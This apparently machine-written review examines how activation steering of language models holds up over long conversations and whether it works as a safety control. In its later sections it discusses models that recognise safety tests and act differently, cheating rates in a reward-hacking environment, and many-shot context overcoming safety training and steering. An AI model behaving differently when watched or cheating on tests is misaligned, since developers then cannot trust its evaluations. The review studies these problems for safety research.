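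The effect of adding a vector depends more on the vector's direction than on the type of edit, and the vector's name does not reliably indicate that effect. Sauter and Schirmer built a vector for sensitivity to context, but its effect was close to a shift in the model's prior. Lou and colleagues' vector appears to reduce the weight the model gives its context when it steers towards stored knowledge, but reversing the vector does not appear to increase that weight.

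The effect of steering depends partly on where it is applied. Editing the last token after the final attention layer can't change what information the model takes in from its prompt, so apart from rescaling, it can only shift the model toward or away from particular answers. Query steering, at the other extreme, changes how much weight the model gives each token. Most steering falls between these extremes and can do both.

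The effect of steering strength also depends on the layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) examines contrastive activation addition across layers and strengths, and describes the usable settings as an "operating frontier" rather than a universal control knob. A result at one layer and strength may therefore not hold at another, even for the same behaviour and method. The evidence for the prior-shift account is strongest for persona vectors added at the layer where they work best.

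## Does steering keep its effect over long contexts and conversations?

The persona experiments measure a single "Yes" or "No" answer after at most 128 short examples. A chatbot conversation may last twenty turns, and a reasoning model may write fifty paragraphs before it answers. The effect of steering can persist over such lengths in three senses. It can last through thousands of tokens unrelated to the concept. It can withstand contrary evidence, such as examples of the opposite behaviour. It can also continue after the developer stops steering.

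Suppose a persona starts at log-odds of −4 and steering adds 4, so the model answers in persona half the time. If steering shifts the model's prior, irrelevant text should leave that probability at 50%. Sixteen examples of the opposite persona would subtract 4 and lower it to 1.8%, even though steering still adds 4. A drop in the probability therefore doesn't show that steering has weakened. Only a test that varies the contrary evidence can distinguish a shift in the prior from a change in how the model weighs evidence.

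### One edit or thousands

A language model stores the keys and values that each layer has computed for earlier tokens in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Adding a vector to a token's activation at layer 12 changes the keys and values stored for that token in the layers above. Later tokens then attend to these changed keys and values, even if steering has stopped.

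If a researcher adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt, it directly affects only the first token of the answer. It can affect later tokens only through the stored state for that prompt token and the words already written. In the coin-flip test by Li and colleagues, sixteen new flips removed most of the effect of such an edit. *Asking Forever* (2026), which studies an attack that prolongs conversations, therefore repeats the edit at the last token of each user message for at most nine turns out of ten. It leaves the final turn unsteered so that the model answers the user's original question, which works only if the effect largely ends when the edits stop.

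Steering every token edits the current token's state and also fills the cache with edited states from earlier tokens. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly over an unedited 300-token prompt and a steered 300-token reply, half of its attention goes to edited tokens. After ten such replies, the share is 91%, ignoring the user's later messages. This build-up has a limit because attention weights add up to 1, but a steering strength that suits the first reply may be too high for the tenth.

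### Twenty turns with every token steered

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards concepts such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation. For each method, they ran 30 conversations of 20 turns and kept the edited states in the cache. After the first request, the user asked generic follow-up questions that depended on the earlier conversation. A second language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed, averaged separately over the first three and last three turns.

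| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |

Contrastive activation addition lost most of its combined score as the text broke down into repetition loops, but the push towards the concept hardly changed. Contrastive covariance steering, the researchers' own method, removes directions along which other concepts also vary, then adds the resulting vector with the same code. Its much better fluency suggests that much of the damage came from unrelated content in the ordinary vector. However, the steering strengths may also have differed, because the researchers tuned them separately for each method on the first turn.

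Xenos and colleagues link the collapse to the edited states in the cache. But they did not run the same conversations with a clean cache, so they can't rule out that the model copies the pattern from the text of an earlier repetitive reply. Some repetition is also normal without steering, because overlap with earlier turns rises as the history grows. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) therefore reports repeated sentences and phrases across turns for both steered and unsteered conversations.

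These conversations contained no evidence against the concept and, if anything, added evidence for it, since a reply full of islands is an in-context example for the next reply. A constant push from steering, together with these examples, could explain why on-concept replies rose from 95% to 98%. The examples can't have had a very strong effect, because the system prompt produced almost as many of them early on and its on-concept rate still fell by 20 points. Either account of steering fits these numbers.

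### An edit that weakens with the conversation

*DIAL* (2026) reports a real loss of concept expression. Its method replaces the fixed vector with an adapter, a small trained network that computes a new edit for every token from a written instruction and the sixteen most recent edited activations. The test used Gemma-2-9B and concepts that were not in the adapter's training data, with ten requests per concept joined into one conversation. Two judge models scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept.

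The adapter scored 1.55 in the first turn, 1.13 in the second and 0.69 in the tenth. A prompt that named the concept only at the start did worse. Its score fell from 1.44 to 0.64 in the second turn and to about the unsteered level of 0.16 by the tenth. A prompt that repeated the instruction in every turn still scored 1.27 at the end. Over turns 2 to 10, the adapter scored 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked alone, so harder requests late in the conversation don't explain its decline.

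About half of the adapter's loss came between the first and second turns, when the conversation was still short. This suggests that the cause was the training data, which contained only single requests. A new version, trained with one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of the requests, largely avoided the loss. Its overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original adapter's score had dropped to 0.75 by the tenth.

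The adapter's edit depends on the activations it reads, so a long conversation can change the edit. In the formula for log-odds, the strength m may have fallen while a and the evidence weight w stayed the same. A fixed vector doesn't change with the conversation, so we can infer little from the decline about how a model steered with one weighs evidence.

### Thirty turns in a role

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, compared steering with prompting for occupations such as cashier, professor and mergers lawyer. Each role's steering vector was the difference between activations under the role's system prompt and under the default prompt. Each condition had 18 conversations of 30 turns, and a judge model scored how well every reply fitted the role, from 0 to 3. The table gives the average scores for the first five and last five turns.

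| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 2.37 → 2.19 | 2.44 → 2.11 |
| Role vector | 2.42 → 2.32 | 2.16 → 2.03 |
| Role vector, edited states kept | 2.39 → 2.27 | 2.18 → 1.91 |
| Prompt and vector | 2.62 → 2.21 | 2.44 → 2.24 |

On Qwen, the role faded at a similar rate under steering and under prompting (p = 0.071 for the difference). Over the last five turns, the share of fully successful replies was 13.3 percentage points higher under steering, but the researchers chose that window after seeing their first results and call the difference suggestive. On Llama, the role faded a little more slowly under steering than under prompting, probably because it started lower and had less room to fall.

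The second and third rows compare steering with and without a build-up of edited states. In ordinary steering here, the model processed the earlier conversation without the vector, so only the words it had written under steering carried over. In the other condition, it reused the states stored during steering. The rate of decline didn't differ reliably between the two conditions on either model (p = 0.66 and p = 0.33). Stored edits therefore don't always ruin a conversation, at least when the vector is 15% to 25% as long as a typical activation. With 18 conversations, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

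With Qwen, adding the vector to the prompt initially scored 0.25 higher than the prompt alone, but this lead shrank to 0.02. A constant shift in log-odds doesn't easily explain the decline, because scores had by then moved away from the maximum of 3, which should have made such a shift easier to see. With Llama, however, the lead grew from zero to 0.13. The length and content of the conversations also changed together, so even Qwen's shrinking lead doesn't show whether steering weakened or the model came to give less weight to both the prompt and the vector.

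### Editing only the paragraph breaks

Reasoning models often interrupt a solution with "Wait" or "But" and check it again. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a vector that pushes such a model to continue instead, and added it only at paragraph breaks. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B on 120 maths questions, the vector had the same magnitude as the activation it was added to. Without steering, 41.8% of the sixth to tenth paragraphs and 46.8% of the 31st to 50th opened with a sign of doubt. With steering, the figures were 0.4% and 0.0%. A random vector of the same magnitude, added at the same places, left the rates close to those without steering.

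Because these rates are so close to zero, they can rule out a large loss of steering's effect but not a small one. Steering lowered the log-odds of a paragraph opening with doubt by about 5.2 in the earlier group. If half of that effect had worn off by the later group, about 6% of paragraphs would have opened with doubt, which the test should have detected. If a fifth had worn off, the rate would have been 1.4%, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a small sample.

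The edit was made anew each time, so these figures show that the fortieth edit works about as well as the fifth, but not that the effect of any edit lasts. To measure the effect of old edits, Vitenko ran 789 steered answers through the model twice more, once with the vector at the paragraph breaks and once without it, keeping the text the same. For tokens directly after a break, the median change in probability was almost 800-fold. All the other tokens could be affected only through the cache. For these, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

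So the stored edits had almost no effect on later tokens, on average. But most tokens in a maths solution follow almost automatically from the words before them, so an average over 1.9 million tokens could hide an influence on the few where the model chooses between approaches. Both runs also contained the text written under steering, and an edit's effect can last simply because the model keeps reading that text.

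Fine-tuning can also preserve the effect of steering after the vector is removed. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on solutions it had written while steered. Without steering, the fine-tuned model used 33.2% fewer tokens on 1,000 maths questions. Fine-tuning on the unsteered model's shortest solutions reduced token use by only 0.2%.

The effect of a single edit also depends on where it is made. Vitenko computed a separate vector at each paragraph break and added it once, scaled to a quarter of the activation's norm. Just before a "Wait", the push to continue lowered the rate of doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, a change of −2.26 in log-odds. Before ordinary paragraphs, where the model was going to continue anyway and there was little to edit, it changed the log-odds by −0.33, no more than a random vector did. Because the vectors differed between the two places, this result doesn't count against a constant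 shift.

### Can a steered model still correct itself?

A model that no longer expresses doubt as it reasons might never fix its mistakes. Vitenko tested this on 387 questions, mostly grade-school maths that the small model often got wrong. The model reasoned without steering until it gave the same answer at four consecutive checks, at which point 39.5% of the answers were right. It then continued from that same text both with and without the vector.

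Without steering, 53.2% of the final answers were right. With steering, 53.0% were right, although the model did only a quarter as much further reasoning. The steered model evidently still replaced wrong answers. Not all of these corrections came from reconsideration, because the model reached 49.4% accuracy when it had to stop reasoning at once and write out its answer. The 95% interval for the effect of steering runs from −3.2 to +2.7 percentage points, so a modest loss is also possible.

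Steering lowered accuracy on harder problems, by 8.2 points on the hardest fifth of the levels in a standard maths test and by 7.0 points on competition problems. The discarded checks may have been necessary for these problems, though Vitenko notes that other side effects of steering could also be responsible.

Counting words such as "Wait" can also miss corrections. On one problem about the area of an ellipse, the steered model checked its result geometrically without expressing doubt. When Vitenko blocked the English doubt words instead of steering, the model kept checking in Chinese.

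This vector steers the model away from starting a check, not towards a wrong answer. A mid-answer correction therefore needn't mean that evidence has outweighed a shifted prior, or that anything else has overcome the steering. A better test would steer the model towards a particular wrong answer and track that answer's log-odds as the reasoning proceeds.

Even then, the model's own reasoning is hard to interpret as evidence because steering changes the reasoning that the model writes and later reads, while in-context examples stay the same. Constant steering could produce a growing gap between the steered and unsteered models because the steered model keeps adding arguments that favour the steered behaviour to its own context. Researchers can avoid this by writing the reasoning in advance and giving both models the same text, as Vitenko did to measure the stored edits.

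### A long passage in the opposite style

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, come closest to testing steering against increasing amounts of contrary text. Before a conversation, they inserted 8,000, 16,000 or 24,000 tokens of assistant replies in a style opposed to the target, then tried to keep the model in the target style. They compared a prompt, contrastive activation addition and their own method, which turns a written reminder into extra keys and values that a few chosen layers can attend to. A judge model scored each reply's style from 1 to 10.

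The table averages their scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over six target styles: warm, formal, assertive, cautious, dismissive and anxious.

| Method | 8K tokens | 16K | 24K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.86 | 4.79 | 4.87 |
| Prompt | 6.00 | 6.26 | 6.13 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 5.16 | 5.15 | 5.21 |
| Memory Inception | 5.16 | 5.13 | 5.13 |

The gain from contrastive activation addition stayed between 0.30 and 0.37 however long the opposing passage was. But tripling the passage left the unsteered model's style almost unchanged (first row), so the extra text added hardly any net evidence. The steady gain is therefore consistent with a prior shift but doesn't establish one, because we can't estimate how much weight the model gives the evidence when the evidence barely changes.

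For some styles, steering also had so little effect that it will look stable under any amount of opposition. On the dismissive style, contrastive activation addition scored between 1.16 and 1.20, compared with 1.06 to 1.07 without steering, on a scale that starts at 1.

The assertive style is more informative because the passage affected the unsteered model's score, which fell from 6.79 with 8,000 tokens to 6.26 with 16,000. The steered score fell only from 7.25 to 7.22, so the gap doubled from 0.46 to 0.96, as expected if steering made the model give less weight to the opposing text. With 24,000 tokens, however, the unsteered score recovered to 6.50 and the gap narrowed to 0.71. This is only one style out of six, and the ratings can't be converted to log-odds, so the pattern is more a reason to run a proper test than evidence that steering changes how the model weighs its context.

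Liu and colleagues report that on Qwen3-30B-A3B, all the methods weakened on average as the passage grew, and that their own weakened least. Prompting's small effect on the dismissive style disappeared, as its score for the whole conversation fell from 1.61 to 1.00. The passage became longer and more opposed at the same time, so either change could have caused the decline. Testing a neutral passage of each length would separate the two, as the town library passage did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

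An instruction that stays in force can also oppose steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* gives Llama-3.3-70B a malicious system prompt and steers the model against it. In one set of conversations, the prompt tells the assistant to conceal several aspects of a failure, and a simulated user asks about one of them in each of five turns. This tests whether steering keeps its effect despite a standing instruction. But because the instruction's strength is fixed, the test can't show how steering's effect changes as contrary evidence accumulates.

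### From chat to agents

An agent reads files, instructions and tool results between its own replies, so moving a steering vector from chat to an agent changes both the length of the context and the evidence in it. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues list tool use among the settings in which their role vectors have not been tested. A natural measure of transfer is the share of agent runs that show the behaviour divided by the share of chat runs that show it at the same steering strength.

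That ratio can't show why steering became less effective. Suppose that in chat the behaviour has log-odds of −2 + 4 · m. In an agent, the context might lower the log-odds by another 2 without changing the effect of steering. Or the agent might be unable to carry out the behaviour in 43% of tasks at any steering strength, for instance because it lacks the necessary tool.

| Setting | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
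|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Agent, curve shifted | 12% | 50% | 98% |
| Agent, lower ceiling | 28% | 50% | 57% |

At steering strength m = 1, both agents show the behaviour 57% as often as the chatbot. Doubling the strength nearly closes this gap for the agent with the shifted curve but barely narrows it for the other. Only the shifted curve fits a model in which the effects of contrary evidence and steering add up. To recognise such a shift, a researcher has to measure the whole curve in both settings, including at m = 0, which shows how often the agent produces the behaviour without steering.

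Any comparison between early and late turns at one strength has the same ambiguity. At a single setting of its control, the adapter in *DIAL* kept 45% of its first-turn concept score by the tenth turn. Later turns may need a stronger edit, or there may be no setting that restores the original score. The version trained on longer contexts did much better with the same language model, so the drop was at least partly due to the edits.

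## Can steering be relied on as a safety control?

A developer who steers a model away from a harmful persona needs to know how much contrary context would overcome the steering, and how much the steering impairs ordinary use. If steering shifts the prior, the developer can calculate that amount of context, but a long enough prompt can supply it. If steering lowers the weight the model gives to evidence, the protection holds against longer prompts, but the model may also discount corrections, instructions and facts that it needs.

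### The size of the margin

On the prior-shift account, the margin is the crossover point:

N*(m) = [−(a · m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the worked example (a = 4, b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5), this becomes (4 − 4m)². The table also gives a stricter margin, the largest number of examples that keeps the persona's probability below 1%. The last column shows the crossover for a model that learns twice as much from each example (γ = 2).

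| Steering strength (m) | Crossover at 50% | Stays below 1% up to | Crossover if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | never below 1% | 4 |
| −1 | 64 | 11 | 16 |
| −2 | 144 | 54 | 36 |
| −3 | 256 | 130 | 64 |

The first unit of steering delays the crossover by 48 examples, the second by another 80 and the third by another 112, because later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. If evidence grew linearly with the number of examples (α = 0), every unit would delay the crossover by the same number.

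The usable range of steering strengths limits the total margin. Different personas in Llama-3.1-8B had limits of m = −3 and m = −1.5, which, with the numbers above, would cap the margin at 256 and 100 examples respectively. Stronger steering pushes answers towards an even split, so a developer who responds to a failure by steering harder could turn a model that matches the persona 1.8% of the time into one that matches it half the time.

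A 50% probability of the persona answering is also a poor threshold for safety. At m = −1, the crossover is at 64 examples, but the persona's probability passes 1% after 11. Even with no examples, it is 0.03%, or about 335 persona answers in a million.

Faster in-context learning shrinks the margin. When α is 0.5, doubling γ divides every crossover by four. Llama-3.1-70B learned the personas faster than the smaller models, so a margin measured on a small model may greatly overstate the margin on a large one. But a larger model might also respond more to steering or start with a lower prior, and either would widen the margin. If a, b and γ all doubled, the margin would stay the same.

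Short tests can miss how quickly behaviour changes near the crossover. At m = −1, the persona's probability is 1.8% with 16 examples, 12% with 36, 50% with 64 and 88% with 100. With γ = 2, it rises from 12% to 88% between 9 and 25 examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that predicting such thresholds may be essential for controlling models safely.

### What a lower evidence weight would cost

Halving the evidence weight also moves the crossover from 16 to 64 examples, but it protects less than the prior shift in prompts with fewer than 64 examples and more in longer ones. It would suit a developer who is mainly worried about very long prompts, but not one who needs a low rate of the unwanted behavior in every conversation.

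The two kinds of steering also combine differently with a safety instruction, because steering that reduces the weight of the context weakens the instruction too. In the prompt with 64 examples, both kinds bring the probability of the persona to 50%. Suppose we add an instruction that subtracts 3 from the log-odds of an unsteered model. Under the prior shift, the instruction has its full effect, so the log-odds fall to −3 and the probability to 4.7%. If steering halves the weight of everything in the context, the instruction subtracts only 1.5 and the probability is 18%.

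If steering reduced the weight a model gives its context, its factual answers would also become less reliable. Suppose a medical assistant starts with log-odds of −3 that a common drug is unsafe for a patient, and a note about an allergy adds 5. The log-odds become 2, a probability of 88%. With half the weight on the note, they become −0.5, or 38%, and the assistant considers the drug probably safe. A shift that affects only the persona would not change the 88%. Luo and colleagues found a harmless version of this failure in maths problems, where steered models overlooked stated prices and speeds.

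Lowering the weight a model gives to examples in its context would be welcome if it affected only examples of the harmful persona. Even then, a correction might depend on the same weighting. If the model has already slipped into the persona, examples of good behaviour that should bring it back could also count for less.

### Safety training as a comparison

Developers mostly make models safe by training them, and training raises the same question as steering. The experiments of Arora and colleagues date from 2024, so they are history as a description of current models, but they remain a useful comparison. For an unwanted behaviour (+) and its alternative (−), their Bayesian law implies

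log-odds = log(ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) + K · n · log(P⁺ / P⁻)

Here ρ is the prior of each, P is the probability that each gives to an example of the unwanted behaviour, n is the number of examples and K is the efficiency of in-context learning. Training could lower the prior, or it could make the examples less informative by changing P and K. A hundredfold cut in the prior odds subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds. If each example adds 0.5, about nine examples offset the cut.

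To see which parameters training changes, the researchers trained small models from scratch on text from five synthetic sources, then trained them further to favour one. Supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model only text from the favoured source, strongly changed the priors even in small amounts but didn't change the model's knowledge of each source. Larger models needed more of it before their priors changed. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, changed the model's knowledge of every source and even lowered the probabilities it gave to text from the favoured one. So training can change more than a model's priors, though not always usefully.

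In Llama 3.1 8B, assistant training lowered only the prior of harmful behaviour. The fitted probability of that behaviour still approached its ceiling as examples accumulated in the context, which shows that long contexts can weaken the safeguards from training.

Arora and colleagues say that their law accurately predicts when suppressed behaviour returns. Most of the support comes from fitting complete curves, which is easier than forecasting them. In the fits for small models, the law's typical error was 7.0% of the average probability after supervised fine-tuning and 8.5% after preference optimisation, and three non-Bayesian formulas did slightly better. When the four formulas forecast each curve from its first 5%, the law had the lowest error, 4.9% compared with 6.2% for the next best, but this test used the small models before either kind of training. On seven instruction-tuned models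 with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the law's average error was 16%, about the same as for the other formulas.

A developer could therefore use several formulas to predict the curve. The conclusion that training changed only the prior depends more on the Bayesian formula being right than the prediction does. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

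A model's safety can depend on both its training and its context. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its answers, both to single requests and in longer conversations. Steering that reduced the weight the model gives its context would put this improvement at risk.

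### How laboratories use steering

The published examples from laboratories mostly concern testing. A model may behave differently when it detects a safety test than in normal use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The probes also classified existing safety tests correctly, which suggests that the model already represents these tests as artificial. If so, a good score may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

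In 2025, Anthropic tried to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, its researchers found that the model had become increasingly aware of tests during its later training. They steered it along contrasts between prompts with scenarios labeled as real and prompts with scenarios labeled as fictional. They also used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate components, some of which responded to evaluations. Steering reduced how often the model said it was being tested. However, different vectors gave contradictory results, according to Paper Notes' summary of *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*.

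It is hard to check whether steering makes a model behave in tests as it would in deployment when nobody knows how it behaves in deployment. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, therefore trained a model to behave differently in the two settings. They first trained it on documents stating that it writes type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. They then rewarded it for writing them in evaluations. Steering made the model write code in tests as it would in deployment. The steering vector came from the model before any of this training, so a developer may be able to build one before a model learns to treat tests differently. But type hints are a harmless habit that the researchers trained in deliberately, and a model's reasons for behaving well in a safety test could be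 more varied.

Anthropic continued this work with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, its researchers looked for signs in the activations that the model recognised a test without mentioning it, then studied the effect of suppressing them. In its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a method that reads activations without editing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method, which translates an activation into a written description.

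Anthropic also briefly used steering as a safeguard in a released product. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests and steer the model, without telling the user, to keep it from helping develop frontier AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic changed this within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. The user now sees a switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the hidden safeguard would have affected about 0.03% of traffic.

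The objection to that safeguard was its secrecy, which matters more if steering makes the model give less weight to evidence. Users can allow for a switch to another model if they see it, but if a steered model overlooks a number in a file, they can't tell whether steering or an ordinary mistake was the cause.

### Tests full of cues

In these tests, the relevant concept is "this is a test", and the evidence for it is cues such as invented company names or an unlikely opportunity to misbehave. Suppose the model starts at log-odds of −1 and each cue adds 1. With three cues, the log-odds are 2, a probability of 88%. Shifting the prior log-odds by −4 lowers that to 12%. With eight cues, the probability is 99.9%, and the same shift lowers it only to 95%.

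If steering then leaves the model's behaviour unchanged in the second test, the model may behave the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, as the developer hopes, or it may still be almost certain that it is being tested. Steering is therefore least informative in the most artificial tests, where developers need it most. Removing five cues from the eight-cue test would lower the log-odds more than the vector does, and doing both would bring them back to −2.

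Steering the model to give the cues less weight would not solve the problem either. At half weight, the model is still at 95% in the eight-cue test. A much lower weight could hide the cues, but it might also make the model misread the task, and the model would then again behave differently than in deployment.

A vector might also stop the model from mentioning a test without changing what it has inferred. Even without steering, a model can recognize a test and not say so. In one long simulated conversation from the audit of Mythos 5.1, a user had become heavily dependent on the model, and nobody mentioned graders. The model responded well, but the readouts of its activations repeatedly described the conversation as a scored exercise. Counting how often a model says "this is a test" would miss such cases.

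A single cue can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming environment that tempts models to cheat, describing it as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, a change of −1.9 in log-odds. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%, a change of −0.2. peralice calls the result very tentative, and this comparison covers only one environment.

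A developer could use this to test the steering vector. If the vector hides the cue, the cheating rate with the line present should return to about 34%. The developer could then add more such lines to see how many the vector can offset. The developer should also apply the vector without the line. If cheating rises just as much, the vector may be pushing the model towards cheating instead of hiding the test.

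The steering direction may need to represent more than the fact that the model is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The line that peralice added also hinted at an objective, which may be why it worked.

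All six models also did worse in the tests than in production. Developers usually worry about the reverse, that models behave better when they recognise a test. Suppressing recognition could therefore raise or lower a safety score, so developers can't assume that a steered score is a conservative estimate.

The need for such measurements is growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 were scored as showing that the model's recognition of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Repeating the audit at several steering strengths, with the cues held constant, could provide an estimate.

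### One layer among several

Steering has advantages as part of a larger set of safeguards. A developer can add or remove it without retraining the model, and can apply it only to certain requests. Because it acts inside the model, a user who can only write prompts cannot remove it. If steering shifts the model's priors, its effect adds to those of training and safety instructions, so a modest vector can keep the model below a threshold for unsafe behavior when neither training nor instructions would do so alone.

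Other safeguards can cover cases that exceed steering's margin. For example, the examples that overcome steering may not affect a classifier, a separate model that checks requests or replies. Suppose steering holds persona answers to 1.8% with 16 examples, and a classifier misses 5% of them. If the two fail independently, persona answers that get through make up 0.09% of all answers. With 64 examples, steering alone allows 50%, and the two together allow 2.5%. If the classifier also does worse in long conversations and misses 20%, the combined figure rises to 10%. Adding a classifier therefore helps less if it tends to fail in the same conversations as steering.

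Safety layers can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 comes with classifiers that may block a conversation or hand it to another model. When Anthropic tested the whole system, switching models caused small regressions on several measures because the replacement model was less aligned. The replacement was also less capable of giving dangerous help, so only a test of the complete system can show the net effect on safety.

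Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several safeguards that do not depend on the model's inferences, including isolated environments, reviews of code changes and monitoring of what models do. These limit the damage if a model's behaviour changes past some threshold of context. A limit on conversation length would help for the same reason, provided it is set well within the measured margin. Capping activations could in principle remove the crossover altogether, but some jailbreaks still worked against a cap. None of this protects a model whose weights are public, since anyone who runs it can leave out the steering.

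### Checks a developer should run

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that a safety claim can't be sounder than the evaluation behind it. For steering, the first requirement is to measure the margin up to the longest context the product allows, because extrapolating from short prompts is unreliable. Suppose steered log-odds are −8 with no examples and −4 with 16. The crossover is then at 43 examples if α is 0.3, 64 if α is 0.5, and 161 if α is 0.7.

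The test should look for the point where failures reach the highest rate the developer can accept, rather than 50%. When the answer is a single word, the model's probabilities give the failure rate directly. For longer replies, developers need many samples to estimate it. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 independent replies would still contain no failures about one time in twenty. Developers should repeat the measurement for every new model version and vector, because γ, a and the usable range may change. They should also test strengths slightly above and below the chosen one to make sure it isn't close to the point where steering breaks down.

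A developer can test whether steering changes how a model weighs its context by giving the steered and unsteered models prompts with mixed evidence. Some prompts should contain examples of the harmful behaviour followed by a correction, others the same examples with a safety instruction, and others neutral text of equal length. If the correction shifts the log-odds of the harmful behaviour as much in the steered model as in the unsteered one, steering has not changed how much weight the model gives the correction. If it shifts them less, the developer should reduce the steering or change the vector before relying on instructions as a second layer of protection.

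Developers should monitor accuracy separately on tasks whose answers depend on the context. A test with short questions would have missed the retrieval failures that Luo and colleagues found in long prompts, so the test should place facts inside documents as long as those that users supply. It should also include questions that the model can answer from training, for comparison. After release, a rise in replies with false claims that information is missing is a warning sign that is easy to track.

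Finally, developers should compare these results with behaviour in production, where the cues differ. OpenAI is starting to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. For a steered model, the comparison needs to include the steering, because a vector that works in an obvious test may be used with longer documents, less explicit instructions and more persistent users once people depend on it.
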